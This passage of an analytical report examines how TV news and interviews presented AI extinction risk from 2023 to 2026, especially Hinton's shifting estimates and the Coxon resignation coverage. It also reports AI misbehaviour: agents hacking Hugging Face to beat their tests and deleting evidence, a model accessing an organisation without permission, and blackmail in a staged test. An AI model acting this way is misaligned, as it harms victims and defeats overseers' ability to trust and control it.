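None of the seven mentions superintelligence or extinction. The centre argues for international limits because people could use AI to spy, manipulate and destabilise. Its allies include the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, along with a children's advocacy group, a national-security think tank and a Buddhist group. Such a broad alliance can probably agree on testing and liability more easily than on Yudkowsky's forecast. As a result, viewers who leave the cinema afraid of extinction find a policy programme mostly about other dangers.

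Organisers also used the film to start discussions. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) describes a panel at Dartmouth College, held after a screening on 28 May, that turned from predictions of superintelligence to who benefits from decisions about AI, a question close to the one Tallerico had found missing from the film. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, put a notice on its website telling visitors to watch the film.

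Netflix added *The AI Doc* in the United States on 15 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The centre's announcement, *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), said that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it easily, and asked each reader to share it with five others or host a screening. That figure refers to people with access, not people who watched. One reader in Australia replied that she could not find the film on any service she subscribed to.

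Roher and Harris discussed the film on 8 October in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), whose introduction mentioned the year's AI-driven hacks. The Utah public-radio programme RadioWest followed on 13 October with *Worried About AI?* (2026). In the spring Roher had said he thought things would be OK with enough care, but by October he said he was "really scared" and struggling to put what he had learned out of his mind.

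Harris told Democracy Now! that the race will change once the people in it fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to a rival. That depends on what the companies fear. Take again two companies that gain 3 points each if both are careful, while one that rushes alone gains 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose both now believe they would lose 10 points each if both rushed. Neither would want to rush against a rival that is certain to rush, but each would still be tempted to if it expected the other to be careful. That temptation disappears only if a company's leaders also fear the machine they would build by rushing alone.

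## Prize-winning AI scientists in broadcast interviews

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, software that learns by adjusting the strength of its internal connections. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Interviewers tend to begin with such honours. CBS (2023) introduced Hinton as "a godfather of artificial intelligence" when Brook Silva-Braga interviewed him in March 2023. When Silva-Braga interviewed him again two years later, CBS (2025) put "Nobel laureate" first. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026), an Argentine report on a later interview, opened by saying that few scientists have as much authority on AI.

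Such introductions encourage viewers to infer that Hinton understands the technology because he helped build it, and that he therefore knows what it will do to humanity. The second inference is much weaker than the first.

### "Not inconceivable"

In the March 2023 interview, Silva-Braga asked Hinton whether they could put a number on the chance of AI "just wiping out humanity". Hinton laughed and said the chance was between 0 and 100 per cent. He then said the outcome was "not inconceivable", and that he would say no more than that.

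News articles repeated those two words, often without the context. Hinton had just said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons as soon as he had them, and he then said he worried about a political system that needs everybody to be sensible. He seemed at least as concerned about people misusing AI as about machines with their own goals. He also said that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less.

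Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May, and CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* drew on the March interview. According to Fortune (2023), he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business. Interviewers treated him a little like a whistleblower, and he corrected them. When Geoff Bennett of the PBS *NewsHour* asked what he was now free to say, Hinton replied that Google had not silenced him, but that people who work for a company tend to censor themselves (Bennett and Cuevas). Hari Sreenivasan asked much the same question in Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), and Hinton answered, "Not much, really". His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't make his forecast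 more accurate.

He had time to explain his reasoning in both interviews. He told Bennett that an AI with a goal will set itself subgoals, just as a traveller who wants to get to the airport first looks for a taxi. He said it would soon notice that more control makes almost every other goal easier to achieve. He explained this idea, known as instrumental convergence, in everyday language and in less than a minute. To show how such an AI might get control, he described asking a two-year-old whether she wants peas or cauliflower, when she doesn't realise she could refuse both.

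With Sreenivasan, he explained why he had changed his mind about machine intelligence:

1. Engineers can run 10,000 copies of the same model on different computers.
2. Each copy learns from different data.
3. The copies then share the changes in their connections, so each one has what all of them learned.

Hinton said that copies of an AI model can exchange trillions of bits of information a second, while people exchange perhaps hundreds by talking. By those figures, the machines share what they know about ten billion times faster. Hinton has spent his career on questions like this, so viewers had good reason to trust him on it. The comparison supports the first step of the extinction argument, that AI may become much smarter than people, but it has no bearing on what such a system would want.

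He gave neither interviewer a probability. He told Sreenivasan that looking into the future is like looking into fog, with a wall at about five years, and that it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic. He had not signed that spring's open letter because he thought a pause was unrealistic. He wanted about as much money spent on keeping AI under control as on developing it, instead of the roughly 1 per cent he thought control was getting.

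### Thirteen minutes on *60 Minutes*

Scott Pelley's report for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* aired on 8 October 2023 and lasted 13 minutes, according to 60 Minutes' *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported in September that the programme had averaged close to nine million viewers a week in the previous season, and Adweek reported 7.3 million viewers for the edition a week after Hinton's. CBS repeated the report in 2024.

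In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Pelley began by telling viewers that whether they thought AI would save the world or end it, they had Hinton to thank. Much of the interview's message came from Pelley's questions. He asked whether AI systems understand, whether they are intelligent and whether they will become conscious, and Hinton mostly answered yes. "And so human beings will be the second most intelligent beings on the planet?" Pelley asked. "Yeah," said Hinton. *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023) then credited the prediction to Hinton, although he had been agreeing to Pelley's wording.

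Hinton gave GPT-4 a riddle to show that chatbots understand. Some rooms are white, some are blue and some are yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. He wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 told him to repaint only the blue rooms and warned about mismatched shades, which he hadn't thought of. One correct answer, though impressive, does not show how the system would do on a reworded riddle, and Pelley did not try one on air.

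In the shortest and most important exchange, Hinton said that AI systems might take over, and Pelley asked why they would want to. "I'm not saying it will happen," Hinton replied, adding that it was not clear people could stop them from ever wanting to. He had given PBS a much better answer in May. He may not have repeated it, or an editor may have cut it, but millions of viewers heard the warning without the reasoning behind it or an estimate of how likely a takeover was.

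In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Gary Marcus complained of too many "softballs" and almost no effort to press Hinton on his facts, and said he couldn't imagine a political interview this soft. Marcus had been arguing with Hinton about neural networks for years, so he was hardly neutral. But the criticism is fair, and Pelley could have avoided it by asking one or two follow-up questions.

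### A Nobel Prize and a range of percentages

In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded in Stockholm that December, the physics laureate gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would become smarter than people in between four and 19 years. He said his guess a year earlier had been between five and 20 years. Both guesses cover 2028 to 2043, so his estimate had not changed. The following April, PPC Land (2025) nevertheless called "4 to 19 years" a significant acceleration.

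He called it crazy to claim that everything will be fine, and equally crazy to claim that AI will inevitably take over.

Later that month, he told BBC Radio 4 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. Macao News (2024) reported that he had raised his earlier estimate of 10 per cent, although the new range still included that figure. Thirty years is far beyond the wall of fog he had described to Sreenivasan.

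In a 2024 video, Hinton said he thought the risk of "the existential threat" was more than 50 per cent. He didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and his range of 10 to 20 per cent took into account the opinions of everybody he knew. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the campaign website If Anyone Builds It, quotes only the figure of more than 50 per cent, while broadcasters have generally used only the 10 to 20 per cent range.

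Anyone combining expert opinions needs to know whether Hinton's figure is his own estimate or already takes his colleagues' views into account. Suppose his own estimate is 50 per cent and two colleagues each say 5 per cent. If he announces the average, 20 per cent, a viewer who then averages that figure with the colleagues' estimates gets 10 per cent, having counted the colleagues' views twice.

In April 2025 Hinton gave Silva-Braga the same range for the chance of a different event, AI taking control from people. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reported it as his estimate of the chance that this would "eventually" happen. CBS's article left out two qualifications that Nolan included in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Hinton had called the figure a "wild guess", and had said that experts could agree only that the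 chance was very likely more than 1 per cent and less than 99.

By then he was more critical of the companies. In 2023 he had told Sreenivasan that their engineers were best placed to learn how to control a superintelligence. Now he said that the companies were lobbying for less regulation, and that they should use about a third of their computing power for safety. CBS asked the companies he had discussed how much of theirs they used for it, and none gave a number.

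### Maternal instincts

Hinton changed his proposed remedy in August 2025. At Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, he said that trying to keep AI submissive was "not going to work" because the systems would be much smarter than people and would find ways around any restraint (NDTV, citing CNN). Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported that Hinton instead proposed giving AI "maternal instincts".

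The idea grew out of an example in his Nobel interview. He said the only good case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and that evolution had done a lot to make this possible. In 2023 he had used a parent and a toddler to show how easily AI could manipulate people. Two years later, he used much the same relationship to show how people might survive. The gap in intelligence is the same in both examples, so the difference is in what the parent wants.

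The maternal-instincts proposal rightly focuses on a machine's goals, which are central to the extinction argument, but it doesn't explain how to give a machine the right ones. Maternal instincts evolved over millions of years, during which many mothers failed. A mother also doesn't obey her baby. She decides where it lives, when it sleeps and what it may put in its mouth. A superintelligence with perfect maternal instincts might keep everyone safe but let no one make important decisions. Since humanity would not outgrow this dependence as a baby does, people could avoid extinction and still lose control of their future for good.

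The meaning of Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent figure also changed with the CNN interview. In April it had been the chance of AI taking control, but NDTV gave it as the chance of AI wiping out humanity. In December 2025 he told CNN there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI taking over the world, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI warns software engineering jobs may shrink sharply by 2026*. He also said he was more worried than before, so the range is evidently too rough to reflect the change in his concern.

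### *Newsnight*, September 2026

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Victoria Derbyshire interviewed Hinton for the BBC's *Newsnight*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that week, when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction.

Derbyshire asked whether there was a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that Hinton called this extremely hard to estimate and said it would be "very foolish" to assume 1 per cent. He said 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. When Derbyshire repeated the figure without the deadline, he said yes, and she replied, "Wow... oh my God."

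*Newsnight* posted that last exchange on X. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) shows that the lines quoted there omit both the deadline and Hinton's remark that nobody can make a sensible estimate. NDTV wrote in its opening sentence that he endorsed "more than" 10 per cent within the decade, although he had said 10 per cent.

Infobae emphasised Hinton's shorter timescale. He told Derbyshire that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. He had already told CBS in April 2025 that human-level AI could arrive in ten years or less.

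These are the main estimates from his interviews:

| Interview | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS, March 2023 | AI wipes out humanity | None | "Not inconceivable" |
| *60 Minutes*, October 2023 | AI takes over | None | "A possibility" |
| Nobel Prize, December 2024 | AI becomes smarter than people | 4 to 19 years | 50% |
| BBC Radio 4, December 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years | 10–20% |
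| CBS, April 2025 | AI takes control | None | 10–20% |
| CNN, August 2025 | AI wipes out humanity | None | 10–20% |
| CNN, December 2025 | AI takes over the world | None | 10–20% |
| *Newsnight*, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | "Potentially" a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |

If the risk is equal every year, 10 to 20 per cent over 30 years is about 3.5 to 7 per cent over ten. The *Newsnight* figure, if it covers a decade, is therefore a higher estimate of the danger than the Radio 4 one, even though the percentage stayed the same or fell slightly. The risk would not be equal every year, because it depends on when somebody builds a superintelligence, but the same percentage still means something quite different over ten years than over 30.

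### Bengio's warnings and LeCun's replies

Bengio has relied less on percentages. He told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt lost over his life's work, and he gave evidence to the US Senate that July. On 15 September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI. The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology* quotes him saying that "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity". He acknowledged that this was an extreme, and added that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. He spent more of the interview on AI agents that break into companies or persuade people to act against their own interests, and he called for treaties like those on nuclear weapons. His warning is easier to defend than Hinton's percentages because much of it doesn't depend on extinction.

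On 24 November 2026, CBS published an interview headlined *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. It begins by calling him the most cited living scientist and the most cited computer scientist of all time. Most of his citations are for papers on how to build and train neural networks, so they are a poor measure of his skill at forecasting what society will do with these networks.

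LeCun thinks the fear is absurd. JLW Newsletter (2026), a personal newsletter and so a weak source for exact figures, puts his estimate of "doom" at less than 0.01 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for Bengio. It quotes him as saying that extinction by AI is less likely than extinction by asteroid, and gives three reasons:

- Intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate.
- Today's language models are not intelligent in any meaningful sense.
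- Engineers will build "hard-wired" guardrails into future systems.

The first reason does not address the point about subgoals that Hinton made to PBS, because that point does not depend on AI wishing to dominate. The second concerns timing, and would no longer apply if a better kind of AI were built. The real disagreement is over the third. LeCun's guardrails and Hinton's maternal instincts are both ways of building a machine that will not want to harm people. LeCun expects engineers to manage this, while Hinton told *Newsnight* that we still "have to figure out how".

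Viewers rarely heard this disagreement. Pelley named all three prize-winners on *60 Minutes* but did not mention that they disagreed. CBS's April 2025 article said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai shared Hinton's concerns, but omitted LeCun. The opening of CBS's Bengio interview lists LeCun as a fellow "godfather" without saying that he rejects the warning. On PBS, Bennett raised a different objection with Hinton, that talk of a dystopian future distracts from present harms, whereas LeCun's objection is that the forecast is wrong.

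Some appearances and reports did show disagreement among AI scientists. Philipp Grüll's German documentary included both LeCun and Hinton's reply to him. Bengio and LeCun argued on opposite sides of a public Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023. ZME Science's report on the Radio 4 interview said that two of the three "godfathers" feared an existential threat, so readers could infer that the third might not. CBS News' *AI risks*, a September 2026 report on CBS Sunday Morning, included a different sceptic, Andrew Ng, alongside Hinton.

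### What the prizes are evidence of

The Turing Award is no more reason to believe Hinton about extinction risk than to believe LeCun. They won it for the same body of work and agree on how neural networks learn, so their knowledge of neural networks can't explain why Hinton puts the risk at 10 per cent and LeCun at 0.01 per cent. Hinton's Nobel Prize is not a reason to favour his estimate either, because the committee cited discoveries that made machine learning possible, including his work on Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network from the 1980s, and did not assess his predictions.

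Hinton's expertise makes him a strong source on some parts of the extinction argument. When Pelley objected that people had designed these systems, Hinton explained that people design only the learning algorithm, which is "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". The algorithm produces networks that nobody fully understands, which is a good reason to doubt that engineers can simply choose an AI's goals. His expertise is much less useful for judging how governments and other institutions would respond.

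In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2023 he told Pelley that AI was already comparable with radiologists at reading images, and conceded to Sreenivasan that progress had been slightly slower than he expected. He was roughly right about what the software could do, but hospitals still needed radiologists, who do more than read images and who carry legal responsibility for the diagnosis.

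Interviewers also like to point out that Hinton was right about neural networks when almost everyone else was wrong. "I always thought I was right," he told Pelley on *60 Minutes*. Scientists who devoted their careers to unpopular ideas that turned out to be wrong probably always thought they were right too, but *60 Minutes* doesn't interview them. Hinton himself told the Nobel interviewer that most ideas that go against what everybody else believes are wrong, and that a scientist should keep such an idea only until he has worked out why it is wrong.

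Experts are divided over Hinton's concern. The Conversation cited his 10 to 20 per cent estimate and asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. Five people are too few to represent a profession, and many researchers in AI Impacts' much larger surveys share his concern.

In *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, Geoffrey Hinton says his reputation has made him a spokesman and he has a duty to use it, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale", Geoffrey Hinton*, a Romanian report from November 2026. He also told *The Guardian* that he does not consider himself a doomer. He compared the attack on Hugging Face to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and predicted an AI "Chernobyl" in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary shutdown of financial or energy systems. Unlike his extinction estimates, that forecast can be checked by the end of 2027.

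## How news programmes staged the extinction story in 2023 and 2026

Television news items on AI extinction rarely run as long as the thirteen minutes *60 Minutes* gave Hinton, and producers tend to build them from the same parts. On 9 September 2026, PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* used most of those parts in 7 minutes 11 seconds.

| Part | What PBS broadcast |
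|---|---|
| Trigger | Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic the night before |
| Introduction | Concerns about AI "erupted across the tech world today" |
| Quotation | Coxon's line that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" |
| Guest | Amrith Ramkumar, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had interviewed Coxon |
| Number | A "more than 10 percent chance" of extinction within a decade |
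| Opponent | Nobody in person, but Ramkumar described David Sacks's charge that such warnings serve the companies' interests |
| Closing line | "All this doom and gloom with a smile, Amrith" |

The presenter, Geoff Bennett, told viewers that nobody was talking about a chatbot out to kill everybody. Ramkumar then explained recursive self-improvement, in which an AI trains better versions of itself, and said that such a system might learn to reject commands and decide it didn't need people. He did not explain why it would reject commands, which the extinction argument explains through instrumental convergence. Sacks questioned the motives of the people giving the warning but gave viewers no reason to think it was false.

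Ramkumar credited the number to one of Anthropic's top scientists, but a few questions later Bennett attributed it to Coxon, saying that he put the chance at "roughly 10 percent". CBS News later quoted Coxon as putting it at more than 10 per cent "if we don't change the way things are going", a condition missing from the PBS item.

### The pause letter and a White House briefing

In the spring of 2023, documents often prompted the coverage, as there was no attack or resignation like these to report. In late March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization", but did not use the word "extinction".

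Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for *TIME* on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised this at a White House briefing. He told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert expected everyone to die unless there was an indefinite pause, and asked if she agreed that this "does not sound good". People in the room laughed. "Your delivery, Peter, is quite something," she replied, and then described the government's work on AI risks.

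Doocy kept Yudkowsky's most frightening words and his request for a pause. He left out that the warning applied only if somebody built a machine smarter than people, so a viewer who knew only ChatGPT could reasonably have found the claim ridiculous. Still, the president's spokesperson had to answer the extinction warning on camera.

### Musk and the curious machine

In an interview with Tucker Carlson, broadcast on Fox News on 17 and 18 April, Musk said that AI was more dangerous than badly managed aircraft design or car production because it had the potential for "civilizational destruction". He added that the probability was not trivial, "however small one may regard" it. "Civilizational destruction" fitted easily into a headline, and news outlets often left out the remark about probability.

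Musk proposed a remedy, an AI called TruthGPT that would try to understand the universe. He thought it would be unlikely to wipe people out because they are an interesting part of the universe. But biologists find mice interesting and kill them in experiments, so an AI's curiosity would offer people little protection. Musk had registered an AI company in March, the same month he signed the letter asking others to pause. Viewers needed to know this when he criticised OpenAI and recommended his own alternative, though it does not make his fear insincere.

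### The Bengali claim

Scott Pelley's *60 Minutes* report on Google, broadcast on 16 April, was mostly about what AI could do, not extinction. In its most disputed passage, Pelley said a Google program had "adapted, on its own" to Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google executive, said that after very little prompting in Bengali, the program could translate all of the language.

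Margaret Mitchell, who had led AI ethics research at Google, pointed out that the company's own paper on the model, PaLM, listed Bengali in its training text. The share was tiny, about 0.026 per cent, but the whole collection held 780 billion tokens, or pieces of words:

780,000,000,000 × 0.00026 ≈ 203,000,000

Two hundred million tokens would fill hundreds of books. Google replied that it had trained PaLM on Bengali sentences but had not trained it to translate. This narrower claim is still impressive, and it supports the worry that developers cannot predict everything a model will learn. Pelley's version suggested that the model had learned a language without any training data in it, the same mistake Aza Raskin had made about Persian in *The A.I. Dilemma* a month earlier.

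### Twenty-two words on 30 May

The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, kept its extinction statement to one sentence so that people who disagreed about many other things could sign it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

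The statement was short enough for a presenter to read out in full, but it contained no probability, date, explanation or remedy. The BBC's online headline, "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn", was fair but could easily suggest that the signatories expected extinction. A person could sign while thinking extinction very unlikely, because even a 0.1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an average of eight million deaths, which is enough to make the risk a priority.

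Because the company heads had signed, interviewers could also ask them why they were still building the technology that might cause the danger they wanted the world to reduce.

### Clifford's two years

Matt Clifford, who was advising the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on AI, told TalkTV on 5 June that models expected within two years could create threats that would kill "many humans, not all humans". He had in mind people using AI for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. When the interviewer asked about machines surpassing human intelligence, Clifford said that nobody knew when it would happen and that two years was at the "bullish end of the spectrum".

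Clifford had said that within two years AI could have the ability to kill many humans. Newspapers reported that AI could kill many humans within two years, which sounded like a date for the deaths themselves. Some wrote that there were two years to save the world, applying his date to the fate of humanity, about which he had been much less certain. He complained online that the headlines had lost the nuance. A reader who remembered them in June 2025 would have concluded that his prediction had failed, but he had not predicted a catastrophe by then.

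### Winfrey's hour on ABC

Oprah Winfrey had more time for the subject in *AI and the Future of Us*, her ABC special of 12 September 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI told her that governments should work out how to test AI for safety, as they do with aircraft and medicines. Bill Gates discussed the benefits, the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee demonstrated products, and the FBI director, Christopher Wray, talked about crime. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin covered the dangers of superintelligence.

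Critics objected to the guest list before the programme aired. They expected Altman and Gates to use it as a sales pitch, and wanted to hear from artists and from researchers who study algorithmic harm. The programme used its extra time mainly to cover more subjects, as many of the documentaries did, so superintelligence was still only one topic in an hour that also covered fake videos and better medicine.

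### Coxon's resignation on television

Coxon was 27 and had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before posting his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. PBS reported the next day that the post had more than 70 million views, and Forlini (2026), an AI reporter writing in *Fortune*, put the figure at over 150 million a day later. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that three Anthropic researchers had gone public, including Evan Hubinger, who wrote that Coxon was correct.

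Hubinger, who gave the estimate of more than 10 per cent, also said that current models do not threaten extinction. The summary of a CBS News television item, *Anthropic model gains access to third-party organization without permission, company says*, includes his percentage but omits this reassurance. Because the headline is about a real break-in, a viewer could easily infer that the model involved might kill everyone.

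Coxon made the same distinction to Anderson Cooper on CNN. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he said, because the models weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quoted him in full but gave the year 2030 in its headline. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) began with the reassurance, telling readers they did not have to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet". TMZ's summary was closer to what Coxon had told Cooper.

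On Thursday 10 September, Coxon told CBS that what was coming didn't look that different from *The Terminator*, a comparison that many people who worry about extinction avoid. CBS included it in the description of its web article, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), and repeated it three days later in a report on Coxon's former employer.

### Amodei's two paths

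Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on Saturday 12 September calling on the industry to slow down, and gave interviews to CNN and CBS that weekend. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* quotes his answers to Cooper at length. He said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but a 10 per cent chance sounded to him like "a roll of the dice". He preferred to say the danger was very low on the right path and could be higher than 10 per cent on the wrong one.

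An example with invented numbers shows what each way of speaking leaves out. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent on the right path and 19 per cent on the wrong one, and that the two paths are equally likely:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 19% = 10%

Amodei had a good reason to separate the paths, because the single figure doesn't show how much depends on people's choices. But he did not say in his answer how likely the wrong path was, so viewers could not tell how worried to be. He also said that if "we" went too slowly, the wrong people would control the technology. As the head of a company, he has an interest in describing a right path on which his company keeps building.

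Headline writers simplified Amodei's message. The deadline in International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI "Could Threaten Humanity This ..."* came from Coxon's post, not from the answers the article quotes. NDTV Profit headlined *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) with the claim that he backed Coxon's "apocalypse fears", although the article includes his answer about paths.

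Amodei also made Coxon's warning sound more favourable to Anthropic. He told Cooper that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the industry as a whole. Coxon had written in the post that "neither company is acting responsibly". A company can be the most responsible in its industry and still act irresponsibly, so both statements can be true, but viewers needed to hear both to understand Coxon's position.

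CBS asked a more useful question, a follow-up that got Dario Amodei to say what his company would and would not do. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he calls the speed of progress "a warning sign that we need to slow down". When CBS asked whether Anthropic would therefore stop releasing more advanced models, he said, "It doesn't mean that." He meant that the company would test each generation properly and give independent evaluators, whom he compared to food inspectors, permanent access to its models.

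### Douthat's ticking clock

The season premiere of *60 Minutes* on Sunday 13 September ended with a commentary by Ross Douthat, a former *New York Times* columnist and one of the programme's new correspondents. Gilmour (2026) quotes nearly all of it in *Ross Douthat Delivers Dire AI Warning to Close Out 60 Minutes Debut*. Douthat mentioned an AI that had solved a famous mathematical problem in 88 hours, AI systems that had hacked into companies, and Coxon's resignation. He then told viewers, "You don't have to believe that prophecy", but said they should believe that people may have a "narrow window this year, not the next 10" to make AI safe.

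Douthat sounded more cautious than Coxon but gave a much shorter deadline. Only 109 days of the year remained, and he did not give a source or reason for the date or say what anyone should do before it passed. He then advertised the programme, saying "That clock is ticking, and so is ours" over its trademark sound and promising "journalism you can trust".

The A.V. Club's *Ross Douthat gets the Andy Rooney spot* (2026) compared the segment to the closing slot that Rooney, a humorist, had long filled. The segment was a commentary, with no guest or opponent, so nobody could ask Douthat about the date he gave. The Daily Beast focused on the upheaval at *60 Minutes*, which had fired Pelley in June. It also noted that the warning contradicted President Trump, who had said that day that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen.

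### *Sunday Morning* and its sceptic

CBS *Sunday Morning* ran the fullest of these reports on 27 September, with David Pogue as the correspondent. He began with the attack on Hugging Face and explained that OpenAI's agents had been looking for information that would help them beat their tests. He dated the trouble to May, although OpenAI's technical report dates the attack itself to July. He added that OpenAI had disclosed at least 13 similar incidents.

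Pogue also asked why an AI would want to wipe people out, which Pelley's 2023 report on Hinton had not properly answered. Hinton imagined an AI that aims to cut carbon dioxide and decides to get rid of people. Alex Turner, who had resigned from Google in protest that summer and had written the 2022 study on power-seeking, described a business that tells its AI to make as much money as possible and gets a violent takeover. Both examples are modern versions of King Midas's badly chosen wish. They are easy to follow, but they don't explain why an AI clever enough to take over would misunderstand its owner, or why it might understand and not care.

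Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI program, saw no plausible path to extinction. CBS News quotes him saying that extinction stories depend on tiny errors growing into catastrophes while nobody pays attention for "like, a decade". The Hugging Face attack partly supports him, since OpenAI traced it to its own agents in only about a week. But some of the agents had tried to delete evidence of their actions, and a more capable system might hide its actions better.

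Ng also argued that faster progress would lower the risk of extinction, because AI could help defend us against threats such as an asteroid. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in 100 million years, which is about a one in ten million chance in any decade. If asteroids were the only danger, AI's own risk would have to be smaller than the asteroid risk for Ng's argument to work. His argument would be stronger for pandemics, which are much more common, though AI might also help someone start one.

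Pogue told viewers that Ng invests in AI companies, which helps them weigh his answer. Of the five people who gave the warning, four had left AI companies over their concerns or to speak about them more freely, and the fifth, Amodei, still ran one.

In an earlier *60 Minutes* report, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Cooper visited Anthropic and described a staged test in which its AI attempted blackmail. The victims in 2026 were real, which showed that AI can also misbehave when researchers haven't set it up to. However, Coxon told Cooper that the worst current models could do was damage infrastructure.

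### Publicity, balance and alarm

Ng told Pogue that "alarmist statements" about AI are great for publicity. When Pogue asked why a company would benefit from calling its own product dangerous and uncontrollable, Ng replied that attention helps some businesses even when it raises questions. Coxon had anticipated this charge. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says he left two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. This is a good defence of his sincerity, but a sincere warning can still advertise a company. His resignation led to interviews in which Amodei presented Anthropic as the careful competitor.

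The complaint about false balance is harder to judge, because researchers have studied the written press far more than television. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed 760 articles from British news outlets and found that nearly 60 per cent were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. There appears to be no published content analysis of television news coverage of extinction risk in 2023 or 2026, so it is unclear how typical these broadcasts were.

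The published text of Pogue's report makes it possible to count the words quoted from each side in at least one programme. The five worried speakers have about 335, and the two doubters, Ng and Trump, have about 145, or 30 per cent of the total. That share may be too small if the question is whether the risk of extinction is 10 per cent or more, since about half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' latest survey put it that high. It may be too large if the question is whether there is any plausible path to extinction.

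Gizmodo was "gobsmacked" by the reaction to Coxon's "not-at-all breaking news", since AI leaders had been saying such things for years. Coxon agreed that he had revealed no secrets and attributed the reaction to timing. Ramkumar gave PBS the best defence of the coverage, pointing out that an insider was leaving, his claims were severe, and AI systems had just hacked several companies. News programmes need an event to report, and this one made an old argument more relevant. The same logic also produces weaker journalism. In CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, a *60 Minutes* report on jobs, an AI copy of the correspondent Jon Wertheim opens by asking whether AI will end civilisation, then moves on to the "only slightly less grave" question of employment.

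Forlini objected that Coxon's post made people anxious without answering "the most essential question" of what they were supposed to do about it. The broadcasts did include calls for action, such as Amodei's for inspectors and Coxon's for a coordinated global slowdown, but companies and governments would have to carry these out. A presenter could have told viewers which AI bills were before Congress and how to contact their representatives in about the time Douthat spent talking about the clock.

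## Late-night comedy and television satire

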